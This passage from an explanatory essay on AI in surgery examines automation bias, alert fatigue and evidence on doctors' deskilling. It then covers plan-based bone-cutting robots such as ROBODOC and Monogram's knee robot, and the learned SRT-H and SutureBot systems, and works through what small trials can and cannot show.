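But it is weak evidence that experts should defer to the software. Every expert had already found the centre of the sella in every image without help, so the remaining differences were about its edges. Two consultants who marked such images for the training data agreed with each other only to a Dice score of 85.2%. The researchers also chose clear frames, which would have been easier for the software than obscured ones. The paper's counts also conflict, since participants changed 76 of their 144 outlines, but by the reported percentages the score rose or fell in about 100 images.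 The researchers may have counted very small revisions in one figure and not the other.

### Automation bias

Surgeons can also override a system too rarely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms of automation bias. A person may follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no prompt (an error of omission). In gallbladder surgery, an error of commission would be clipping the main bile duct because the software labelled it as the cystic duct. An error of omission would be cutting a duct that the surgeon overlooked because the software hadn't coloured it.

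Both kinds of error occur in ordinary medical practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. When the machine wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another study, in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision to follow the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

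The electrocardiogram result gives a rough value of 0.75 for d, because clinicians rejected three-quarters of the wrong diagnoses. At that rate, clinicians checking a system that is right 95% of the time would be more accurate than the system alone as long as they wrongly overrode fewer than about 4% of its correct answers. The value for a surgeon could be quite different, since a surgeon may have only seconds to judge an image and can't come back to it later.

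Surgeons are also vulnerable to convincing but wrong explanations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment by Leon's team, which gave five language models 15 complex heart surgery scenarios. Surgeons rated the answers, then could revise their ratings after seeing reference answers written by experts. They changed 7.57% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. In the five areas the team considered most important, the share that became unfavourable was 10.16%. The surgeons had most often erred by accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning. Some of the changes, however, may reflect deference to the experts.

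In the formula, automation bias lowers both d and w. If a surgeon accepts everything the system recommends, both are zero, so the surgeon and system together are exactly as accurate as the system alone. Automation bias therefore differs from the problem in the fourth premise, where people wrongly reject good advice. A complacent surgeon doesn't make a good system less accurate but provides no protection when it fails, so a hospital that relied on that surgeon as a safeguard would overestimate its safety.

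The bias is more likely when people are busy, the task is complex or they trust the system. Other people's expectations may also contribute. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, points out that a doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing can seem less risky. He was commenting in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

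Hospitals can reduce the bias but not reliably remove it. The radiotherapy review suggests displaying the system's uncertainty, explaining its reasoning, emphasising that people remain accountable, and teaching users when the system fails. For a gallbladder overlay, this teaching might include showing surgeons clips in which the software coloured the wrong duct. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability displayed to two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

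### Alert fatigue

A warning that sounds when the surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct would prevent some errors of omission. It would also create false alarms, and people who hear many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

Rare injuries make this hard to avoid. Suppose surgeons are about to clip the wrong duct in 0.3% of operations, and that a warning system detects 95% of these mistakes and stays silent in 95% of the other operations. In 10,000 operations:

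| | Wrong duct (30) | Right duct (9,970) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 28.5 | 498.5 |
| No warning | 1.5 | 9,471.5 |

Only 28.5 of the 527 warnings would be correct, or about one in 18. A surgeon who removed 100 gallbladders a year would get about five false alarms a year and a correct warning every three and a half years. The surgeon would see around 17 false alarms before a correct warning came. There would probably be more false alarms if the software checked several times during each operation.

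Developers could raise the threshold for a warning, but the system would then miss more of the dangerous mistakes. They could also make false alarms easier to rule out. A surgeon may tolerate five extra checks a year if each takes 30 seconds, but not if each requires an X-ray. Bad alerts can also cause mistakes. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts in electronic prescribing led to more prescribing errors overall.

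### The Polish study on lost skill

Doctors who use AI regularly may also become worse at working without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss is the colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues.

Four Polish centres introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021, as part of a trial that randomly switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers examined only the colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from roughly three months before the introduction with those from three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to allow for doctors getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

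Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which differed somewhat between the periods.

Other changes could explain the fall, because the trial randomised only which days used AI, not the earlier and later periods. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which left the centres with room for more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in the Science Media Centre's collection that the heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or hurried.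 He also doubted that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

Another result makes the workload explanation more plausible. In the later period, the detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. A heavier workload or different patients would reduce detection with or without AI. But lost skill could produce the same pattern if the AI only partly made up for it, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

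The fall was also uneven. Among the five women doctors, detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the 14 men, it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that was not statistically significant. The women did about a quarter of the later colonoscopies without AI but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the missing detections. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women's skill more. Detection also fell most at the centres that started with the highest rates. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

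The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change, so the additional missed growths were probably less dangerous ones. However, advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to rule out a difference.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter in response to the study, propose a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel wall. The letter calls this skill reallocation and considers it unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish team replied that its work was meant to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions.

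### A Norwegian trial found no loss

A later trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

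| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its starting point, adjusting for differences between patients and doctors. The researchers planned the trial's phases in advance, which makes it better evidence than a retrospective comparison, but they included no group that never used AI. The inexperienced doctors' phases were many months apart on average, so the experience they gained in between could have hidden some loss of skill.

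For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, which narrowly excludes a loss as large as the one in the Polish study. AI also hadn't raised their detection rate, so they may not have relied on it, and doctors who didn't rely on it would have had little reason to lose skill. The two studies leave it uncertain whether using AI erodes doctors' skill, and neither concerned surgery.

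### Whether lost skill would matter

Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, asks whether such a loss of skill would matter. New technology has often made old skills unnecessary. Most doctors today would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, the way doctors did in the 18th century. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replies that AI needs long-term human supervision because its performance can get worse as conditions change. Rosenbluth reports both views in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*.

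Surgeons have had this worry before. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls fearing that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. He says that 15 to 20 years later, they no longer need to (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). His example shows that new techniques can replace an old skill, but he overstates the point, because surgeons still sometimes have to switch to open surgery for a badly inflamed gallbladder.

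Recognising anatomy would be an especially harmful skill to lose, because surgeons need it to correct the software. In the earlier example with w = 0.02, the surgeon and system together were right in 956 of 1,000 decisions. If the surgeon corrected only 30% of the system's errors instead of 50%, the two together would be right in 946, fewer than the 950 for the system alone. Overrides would then make results worse, as in the fourth premise, but only because using the system had weakened the surgeon's judgement. The *JAMA* essay cites the threat of lost skill as a reason to expect AI to pull further ahead of doctors. A hospital could respond by giving the system more control or by helping surgeons keep the skill. The second option is safer while the system still fails in unfamiliar cases.

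Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. But if an overlay prevents injuries, practising without it in real operations puts patients at higher risk. Surgeons could instead practise without the overlay on recorded operations, including some that ended in injury.

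## Robots that cut to an approved plan

A surgeon using anatomy recognition software gets advice but still does the cutting. With a plan-based robot, the surgeon decides beforehand what to remove, and the robot removes it without a hand guiding the tool. Surgeons have used such robots on patients' bones since the 1990s. Bone suits these robots because it keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so a plan made days earlier still fits.

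### From scan to cut

In a hip or knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away bone to make room for artificial parts. With a plan-based robot, the operation usually goes as follows:

1. A CT scan records the shape of the patient's bones.
2. Planning software proposes the cuts needed to fit the implant.
3. The surgeon corrects the plan if necessary and approves it.
4. The surgical team carries out registration, which matches the scan to the patient's body on the operating table.
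5. The robot cuts while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor.
6. If something looks wrong, the surgeon presses the emergency stop.

In terms of the four functions that Nagy and Haidegger describe, the software generates the options, the surgeon selects one, the robot executes it and the surgeon monitors the result.

The robot needs registration because the plan describes positions in the scan, not in the room. In one common method, the surgeon touches points on the bone with a tracked probe. Software then looks for the rotation R and the shift t that bring the corresponding points in the scan (pᵢ) as close as possible to the touched points (qᵢ), by minimising the sum of the squared distances:

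Σ |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

The robot applies the same rotation R and translation t to every point of the planned cut. If t is wrong by 3 mm, the whole cut is 3 mm out of place. If R is wrong by 2 degrees, the error grows with distance from the centre of rotation, to about 1.7 mm at 50 mm and 3.5 mm at 100 mm. A misplaced cut is as smooth as a correct one. Many systems also track markers attached to the bone so the robot can allow for movement, but if a marker slips after registration, the match becomes wrong.

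### ROBODOC in hip replacement

ROBODOC, an industrial robot adapted for surgery, milled the thigh bone for hip replacements. Some hip implants have a stem that sits in a channel in this bone and is held by bone growing onto it instead of by cement. Surgeons normally shape the channel with a hand-held rasp. ROBODOC's developers expected a more exact channel to improve bone growth and reduce implant failures and thigh pain, according to *Evidence for robots*. Doctors first tested it on patients in the US in 1992, but the FDA didn't approve it until 2008, according to *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty*. By then German surgeons had been using it for well over a decade.

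The robot aligned the stem better and filled the channel more completely than hand rasping did, as its developers had intended. It may also have avoided some injuries. In a trial by Nishihara's team, five patients' thigh bones broke during hand rasping, significantly more than in the robot group. In another trial, with 71 patients, those treated with ROBODOC had fewer severe embolisms (blockages caused by material entering the bloodstream).

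A randomised trial that Honl's team published in 2003 was much less favourable. The figures come from *Evidence for robots* and *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*:

| | Robot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 74 | 80 |
| Surgeon had to finish by hand after the robot failed | 18% | Not applicable |
| Hip dislocated | 11 (18%) | 3 (4%) |
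| Repeat surgery on the implant | 9 (15%) | 2 (3%) |

The 18% dislocation rate is 11 out of 61 patients rather than 74, so the comparison seems to leave out the 13 or so patients for whom the robot failed. Leaving them out weakens the randomisation, because they may have had unusual bones. But even if none of them had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would have been 15%, still far above 4%.

It isn't obvious why better-fitting stems went with more dislocations. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, an analysis of randomised trials, notes that these early robots milled only the thigh bone, while surgeons placed the socket by hand in both groups. The plan described the bone in detail, but the muscles around the hip also hold it in place, and damage to them is one possible explanation. In another study, 61% of the robot patients had a sign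 of weakness in the muscles that keep the pelvis level, compared with 26% of the others.

Newer hip robots have a better record, though the evidence conflicts. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty* describes a comparison of more than 16,000 matched patients. Of those who had robot-assisted surgery, 0.09% returned to hospital with a dislocation, against 0.39% of the others. The patients were not randomised, so the hospitals and surgeons may also have differed. The *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* concludes that robots place the parts more precisely but do not significantly reduce dislocations. One reason it gives is that nobody has established the ideal position for each patient. The surgeon may therefore choose the wrong position, and a robot that places the part there accurately may not help the patient.

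### Complaints and lawsuits in Germany

The medical service that advises Germany's public health insurers examined 44 allegations of malpractice after patients complained about ROBODOC operations. *Konsequenzen des Evidenzberichts und der Einzelfallbewertung der Methode Robodoc® für die Begutachtungspraxis* (2005) compares these cases with a review of the published research. The review found no proven benefit and some signs of more complications. The 44 cases included nerve damage, dislocations and other known complications of hip replacement, but none specific to the robot.

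These findings are compatible. If a robot raised the dislocation rate from 4% to 18%, each dislocation would look like one that followed manual surgery. Only a comparison between robotic and manual surgery patients would show the robot's effect, as with the TruDi injury reports.

One case reached Germany's highest civil court. The Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 323/04* (2006) concerns a woman whose surgeon used ROBODOC in September 1995. The five-and-a-half-hour operation placed the implant exactly but damaged a nerve, which left her with impaired movement in her leg and foot.

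The patient lost her case. The court accepted that doctors may use a new method if they have responsibly weighed its expected benefits and risks against those of the standard treatment. It also accepted the lower court's finding that the surgeon made no mistake. An expert had testified that the nerve can overstretch when a surgeon inserts the new socket, and that the surgeon can't always prevent this. If that happened, the injury came from a part of the operation that the robot didn't perform.

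The patient argued that robotic surgery took longer and that this raised the risk of nerve damage. The expert denied that the length of the operation mattered. A study published in 2003 found more nerve injuries with ROBODOC than with manual surgery, but her doctors could not have warned her about that finding in 1995.

The court partly agreed with her about consent. It held that doctors who use a new method must tell the patient clearly that it may have unknown risks, which her doctors had not done. They were not liable for this omission, however, because they had warned her about nerve damage and she had consented knowing that risk. Under this judgment, the surgeon must approve the cutting plan, and the patient must also be able to choose between a familiar method and a new one whose risks nobody fully knows.

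### Cleared robots and other kinds of tissue

ROBODOC's successor, the TSolution One, was one of the most autonomous robots that Lee and colleagues found when they searched FDA records up to December 2023. They counted 49 cleared surgical robots:

| Level of autonomy | Cleared robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (robot assistance) | 42 | 13 |
| 2 (task autonomy) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 (conditional autonomy) | 3 | 3 |

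Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes samples from the prostate and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The FDA first cleared both in 2011 and the TSolution One in 2015, and no new robot reached that level in the next eight years. With all the level 2 and level 3 robots, the surgeon has to review the automated actions and decide which ones the machine should carry out.

The count is almost three years old, but writers still use it. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats its percentages and gives suturing as an example of what level 3 robots can do, although none of the three on Lee and colleagues' list does suturing.

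Plan-based cutting also works on some soft tissue, if the tissue stays in place or the machine can follow it. The AquaBeam, a level 2 robot, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon maps the tissue to remove with a camera and ultrasound, and the robot then directs the jet. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon first holds the eye in position against the machine. One laser then cuts a flap in the cornea and another reshapes the tissue beneath, as *Surgery 4.0* describes. A gallbladder, however, shifts whenever someone pulls on it, so a map drawn before the operation would soon be out of date.

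Not all manufacturers are moving towards hands-free cutting, even for bone. In October 2026, Zimmer Biomet and THINK Surgical (2026) extended an agreement to distribute the TMINI, a hand-held robot from the maker of the TSolution One that compensates for the surgeon's unwanted hand movements. Stryker (2026) introduced a hand-held robotic saw in February and is marketing it to surgeons who like the familiarity of a manual tool.

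### Monogram's knee robot

In July 2025, Monogram Technologies announced the first fully autonomous knee replacement with a robotic saw, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. Earlier robots had already milled bone by themselves, so the claim to be first applies only to sawing. The company's founder, Douglas Unis, watched the operation and considered it final proof of the technology, according to MedTech Dive.

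The robot did not plan and perform the "fully autonomous" operation alone. The mBôs system uses CT scans to help plan the cuts and to set boundaries that keep the saw away from soft tissue, according to Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot*. A person uses a foot pedal to control when the saw cuts, while the robot controls its path.

In March 2025, the FDA had cleared a version of mBôs that Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant company that bought Monogram that October, calls semi-autonomous. According to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces, this version also has a saw on a robotic arm, a foot pedal, a tracker and protective stops. The terms "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" therefore don't explain how the surgeon's role differs between the versions. On the scale from 0 to 5, a robot that cuts to an approved plan under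 supervision is at level 2 or 3, whatever its manufacturer calls it.

The first operation was part of a study of 102 knee replacements at several Indian hospitals, with three months of follow-up. In April, Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced that the study had enrolled all its patients and described the system as "surgeon-guided, autonomous". It gave no results, and none appear to have been published since. The company plans to launch the semi-autonomous version in early 2027 and the fully autonomous one in late 2027 or early 2028, according to ORTHOWORLD's *Zimmer Biomet transformation off to strong start in 2026* (2026).

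Even if none of the 102 operations led to a particular serious complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. One of the main reasons for wanting precise cuts is to keep the implants fixed for years, and three months is too short to show whether they will stay fixed.

On 6 November 2026 Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced a broader idea called Surgeon-Guided Autonomy, which it sums up as "transfer surgeon burden, not control". Software would recommend a plan for each patient, and robots would carry out parts of it under the surgeon's supervision. The company describes this as an aspirational framework, not a product. The surgeon would still select the plan, but this is a weak safeguard if surgeons approve nearly everything the software recommends. Automation bias can affect surgeons as easily when they approve a plan as when they read an overlay.

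### ArthroCut and learned movements

The robots described so far follow a path that software calculates from the plan. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that instead chooses its next action using a learned policy, a rule that software has derived from examples.

ArthroCut adapts a general AI model for images and text. Before the operation, it receives information from the patient's scans and the planned cutting planes. During the operation, it also receives live video with depth measurements, the tracked positions of the bones and the saw, and the state of the robot's joints. It can produce a command to move, align or cut, with numerical values, about every 0.3 seconds. Rules written by the researchers block invalid commands, such as cutting before the saw is aligned.

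The team trained the model on recordings of 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed with a commercial robot, then tested it on artificial bones. In each of seven runs, it attempted the six standard cuts of a knee replacement. Four of the cuts succeeded in all seven runs, but the cut on the shin bone and one of the angled cuts on the thigh bone each succeeded in only four runs. Overall, 36 of the 42 cuts (86%) succeeded.

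A patient needs all six cuts to be right. Two of the cuts each failed in three of the seven runs, so at most four runs had all six right, and only one did if the failures all fell in different runs.

The definition of success is also unclear. In the text, a run succeeds if the error averaged over all six cuts is at most 1.5 mm, but the results table lists success for each cut separately. Averaging could hide a serious mistake, because a run with five cuts off by 1 mm and one off by 4 mm would just pass.

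Lu and colleagues compared ArthroCut with other learned models, all of which did much worse, but not with a conventional robot following a fixed plan, so the comparison can't show that learning improves on the existing method. ArthroCut learned from the recorded commands of a commercial robot, and seven runs on artificial bone did not test whether it would adapt sensibly to a problem missing from those recordings.

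Such a policy would change what the surgeon approves. With a fixed path, the surgeon or an engineer can inspect every planned movement before the saw starts. With ArthroCut, the surgeon could approve the six planes, but the model would choose the movements used to cut them during the operation. A rule requiring a human to decide every movement of the saw would forbid this, but it would also exclude ROBODOC, whose surgeons did not choose each movement either.

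### When registration fails

Suppose a surgeon approves a plan to remove 9 mm of bone from the end of the thigh bone, but the registration is 3 mm off, so the robot removes 12 mm. Did the surgeon decide to remove 12 mm?

When the robot cut 12 mm instead of the 9 mm the surgeon had selected, it didn't decide to do so in the ordinary sense, because it had no alternatives to weigh. The nearest equivalent in manual surgery is a slip of the hand, which is also an error of execution rather than a decision.

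But the surgeon also decided to accept the registration and let the robot start. If the surgeon could have checked the registration by touching a landmark on the bone and didn't, the surgeon can fairly be held accountable for going ahead, even without having chosen the 12 mm cut. But if the check was sound and a marker slipped afterwards, the surgeon made both decisions properly and the patient still lost 3 mm of bone that nobody had chosen to remove.

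If the registration is wrong, the monitor may still show the saw exactly on the planned line, because the picture can depend on the same registration. To use the emergency stop in time, the surgeon needs evidence that doesn't come from the registration, such as the position of the blade on the exposed bone. Measuring the first slice of bone removed could also reveal the error before the remaining cuts, although the surgeon can't put that bone back.

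For plan-based robots, the human-decides rule should therefore require the surgeon to approve the registration as well as the plan, and to recheck the registration if anything has moved. The human-veto rule should require the same checks, because the surgeon needs them to know when to stop the robot.

A learned policy could make failures of this kind either easier or harder to catch. Because ArthroCut receives live video, a future version might detect that the bone isn't where the tracker shows it. But Lu and colleagues report that the present version relies on stable tracking and is sensitive to sensor drift and to markers that temporarily disappear. With a learned policy, the surgeon would have no approved path to compare with the saw's movements, and so might struggle to tell whether an unexpected movement was a sensible correction or the start of a wrong cut.

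## An AI-driven robot that operated on pig gallbladders

ArthroCut chose its own movements but followed a surgeon's cutting planes. SRT-H (Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy) works on soft tissue without a plan drawn on a scan. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) trained the system on recorded demonstrations. It then clipped and cut the two tubes leading to the gallbladder in eight pig organs it had not been trained on, without human intervention. The researchers call this "step-level autonomy", meaning that the robot carried out one step of an operation by itself.

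Some news reports greatly overstated what the robot did. ZME Science reported a full operation with no human help. The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025) referred to a "lifelike patient", although it also said that the robot had performed only a phase of the procedure. There was no patient, because the researchers used gallbladders and livers already removed from pigs, as GDN Online reported.

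### STAR, the earlier robot

SRT-H came from Axel Krieger's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The laboratory had previously developed the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitches together two ends of bowel. An early version did this in a live pig but needed a large incision and considerable human guidance. In 2022, a newer version did it by keyhole surgery in four live pigs, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

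STAR needed tissue marked for its cameras to track, and it followed a fixed plan under a surgeon's supervision. It worked well within those limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, concludes that early supervised systems for this kind of stitching could match or surpass experts in precision and consistency.

SRT-H is more flexible than STAR because it needs neither the markers nor the fixed plan. But it has been tested only on dead tissue, while STAR has been tested on living animals, which are harder to operate on.

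### 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants performed short tasks on pig gallbladders from the console of a da Vinci robot adapted for research. The system recorded camera images and instrument positions 30 times a second. The assistants produced 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 "recovery" demonstrations, which averaged about four seconds each and totaled about 20 hours.

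In a recovery demonstration, the assistant deliberately started from a mistake, such as a missed grasp or a misaligned gripper, and showed how to correct it. Otherwise, the software would have learned only from demonstrations without mistakes and would have had nothing to imitate after its first error.

According to the university's announcement, the robot learned by watching videos of surgeons. But Hansen and colleagues report that the assistants were not clinicians, though a surgical resident had trained them, and that the software learned from recorded instrument movements as well as the video.

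The number of demonstrations also makes the data look more varied than they are. The assistants used non-locking clips and stopped before closing the scissors so that they could repeat the same task on the same tube. Each gallbladder provided an average of about 540 demonstrations. One assistant recorded 94% of the total, on 31 of the 34 organs. The software therefore learned mostly from one person's technique on a few dozen gallbladders.

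### Instructions in words

SRT-H divides the work between two learned policies. The high-level policy takes in the camera images and produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as to place the next clip on the left tube
- a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me"
- a correction flag, which is either true or false

The low-level policy receives the task instruction if the flag is false and the corrective instruction if it is true. It combines this instruction with the camera images to produce the movements of the robot's arms. During training, the researchers set the flag to false for normal demonstrations and to true for recovery demonstrations.

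In one video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the low-level policy moves the clip applier so that both tubes are about to go between its jaws. The high-level policy then issues a correction, the applier moves until it is around only one tube, and the robot places the clip. In other videos, the applier overshoots the tube or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot tries again.

Because the instructions are in words, a person can follow what the robot is about to do and replace an instruction with a spoken one, such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". This makes the robot easier to supervise, but the instructions don't explain its choices. A surgeon who reads that the robot will clip the left tube still has to work out whether that is the correct tube.

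### What the 17 tasks included

Hansen and colleagues divide the clipping and cutting phase into 17 tasks:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Grasp the neck of the gallbladder | 1 |
| Place a clip (three on each tube) | 6 |
| Cut a tube | 2 |
| Return to the starting position | 8 |

Nearly half of the 17 tasks consist of moving an instrument back so that it can be exchanged or receive a new clip. None of them separates the gallbladder from the liver or takes it out, although a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *AI-Trained Surgical Robot Removes Pig Gallbladders Without Any Human Help* lists both among the robot's steps. The same report says that the robot asked for different tools, so "without human intervention" seems to mean only that nobody controlled or corrected its movements.

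People had also done the most dangerous part of the work beforehand. To prepare the organs for training, they dissected away the surrounding tissue until they had the critical view of safety. They left out about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, such as an artery that branched or crossed the duct. The test covered the same phase, so it also began after the dissection.

The robot learned to clip and cut the "left tube" and then the "right tube", typically the duct and the artery. It did not have to work out whether a tube was the cystic duct or the main bile duct. Confusing the two causes most major bile duct injuries. In terms of the four functions of a decision, people had already selected what to cut, and the robot selected and carried out the movements and checked whether they had worked.

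### Results of the test

The robot completed all 17 tasks on all eight gallbladders, or 136 tasks in a row. Each run took just over five minutes, and the robot corrected itself six times on average. It was slower than a surgeon, but its movements were less jerky and it took shorter paths between tasks. Johns Hopkins described the results as comparable with an expert's.

That comparison is mostly about how the instruments moved. Smooth movements and short paths are signs of skill in people, but a patient benefits only if the clips hold and nothing else is damaged. Because the tissue was dead, the experiment couldn't show whether a duct would have leaked bile a week later.

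The robot's self-corrections show that it can recover from its mistakes, which earlier systems with fixed plans often could not. But it made six corrections in each run, so the outcome depends heavily on its ability to detect errors. If it failed to correct 1% of them, about 6% of operations would contain an uncorrected error (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06).

The researchers also changed the robot's starting position and added red dye to imitate blood, which the software had not seen in training. The robot still performed well.

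### What eight successes prove

Eight successes out of eight is a success rate of 100%, but a robot that fails fairly often could also have a run of eight successes. If its true failure rate is p, and each operation is independent of the others, the probability of no failures in eight operations is (1 − p)⁸:

| True failure rate | Chance of eight successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
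| 20% | 17% |
| 31% | 5% |

A robot that failed in one operation out of ten would have had a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. Statisticians often rule out only failure rates that would have made the result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)⁸ = 0.05 gives p = 0.31, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% (a one-sided 95% bound).

This is the highest rate that fits the result, not the most likely one. A failure here would have meant an unfinished task, which is different from an injury. If a surgeon were supervising, many failures would only cause a delay while the surgeon took over.

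Surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in about 0.3% of operations or fewer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot's rate was below 0.3%, researchers would need about 1,000 operations without an injury, since 0.997⁹⁹⁷ ≈ 0.05. If one injury occurred, they would need about 1,580 operations in total.

A thousand tests on pig organs would be laborious but possible. The robot would need only about 83 hours at five minutes per test, though people would spend far longer preparing the organs. This many tests could reveal faults that eight are too few to find, but they would establish the failure rate only for organs that people had selected and dissected in the same way.

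### What the test left out

The dye changed the colour of the tissue but did not behave like bleeding. Blood from a torn artery can fill the area in seconds, hide both tubes and cover the camera lens. SRT-H relies on camera images both to act and to detect its own errors, so it could lose both abilities at once. None of its 17 tasks includes suction, pressure or sealing a vessel, and an instruction to move the gripper slightly left would not stop the bleeding.

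The liver and gallbladder move with each breath in a living body, but in the training recordings one robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright and still while a rack supported the tissue from below. A policy trained on a nearly motionless target may send the clip applier to where the duct was a moment ago. The policy might correct itself, but the duct would keep moving, and missing slightly with scissors can do more harm than missing slightly with an open gripper.

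Inflammation would cause problems earlier, because it can make the critical view impossible to obtain. The robot was trained only on organs with two separable tubes. If a surgeon could not expose them, the robot could not start. If they were only partly exposed, it might mistake a band of scar tissue for one. SRT-H also wasn't trained to change course, whereas a surgeon can switch to open surgery.

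During the recordings, a clamp on the end of the cystic duct kept bile from flowing out. In a living patient, bile would press against the clips for days, which would test whether the work had been done properly. The robot would also have to work through the abdominal wall, close to the bowel and other organs that were absent from the bench. The small extra cameras that SRT-H uses on its instruments to judge depth would have to fit through the incisions and stay clean.

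The method could still work despite these problems. Researchers could record demonstrations with bleeding, movement and inflammation, and add tasks for dealing with them. But gathering enough examples would be difficult, because there would be the least data on the rarest emergencies.

### SutureBot and the difficulty of a whole stitch

Members of the same laboratory tried a similar two-level design on suturing in *SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They collected 1,890 demonstrations, including 454 recoveries, on a synthetic pad used for surgical training. The robot had to pick up a needle, push it through both sides of a wound, pull the thread through and tie a knot. A person marked where the needle should enter and leave.

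The table gives results for the best of the four low-level policies the researchers compared, with ten attempts in each row. When a task failed, they reset the robot before the next task.

| Conditions | Picked up needle | Pushed it through | Pulled thread through | Tied knot | Whole stitch without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| New wound shapes | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
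| New lighting | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Different instruments | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The first row shows how errors accumulate over a long procedure. If the tasks were independent, the chance of completing all four would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 26%, close to the three stitches out of ten the robot completed. SRT-H had to succeed in 17 tasks in a row. Even with a 99% chance of success in each, it would complete all 17 in only 84% of operations.

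The other rows show that the robot's skill was narrow. It could not complete a single stitch when the lighting or the instruments changed, as they routinely do in hospitals. Haworth and colleagues describe its performance as "well below that of expert surgeons".

The researchers also tested whether experience from one operation would help with another. They took a general-purpose robot model, trained it further on about 20,000 recordings, mostly of gallbladder surgery, and then taught it to suture. The extra training did not significantly improve its results. With only ten attempts per model, they could have missed a small benefit, but the finding counts against assuming that a robot that can clip a duct is close to being able to perform other operations.

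### Kidney tumours and errors that can't be corrected

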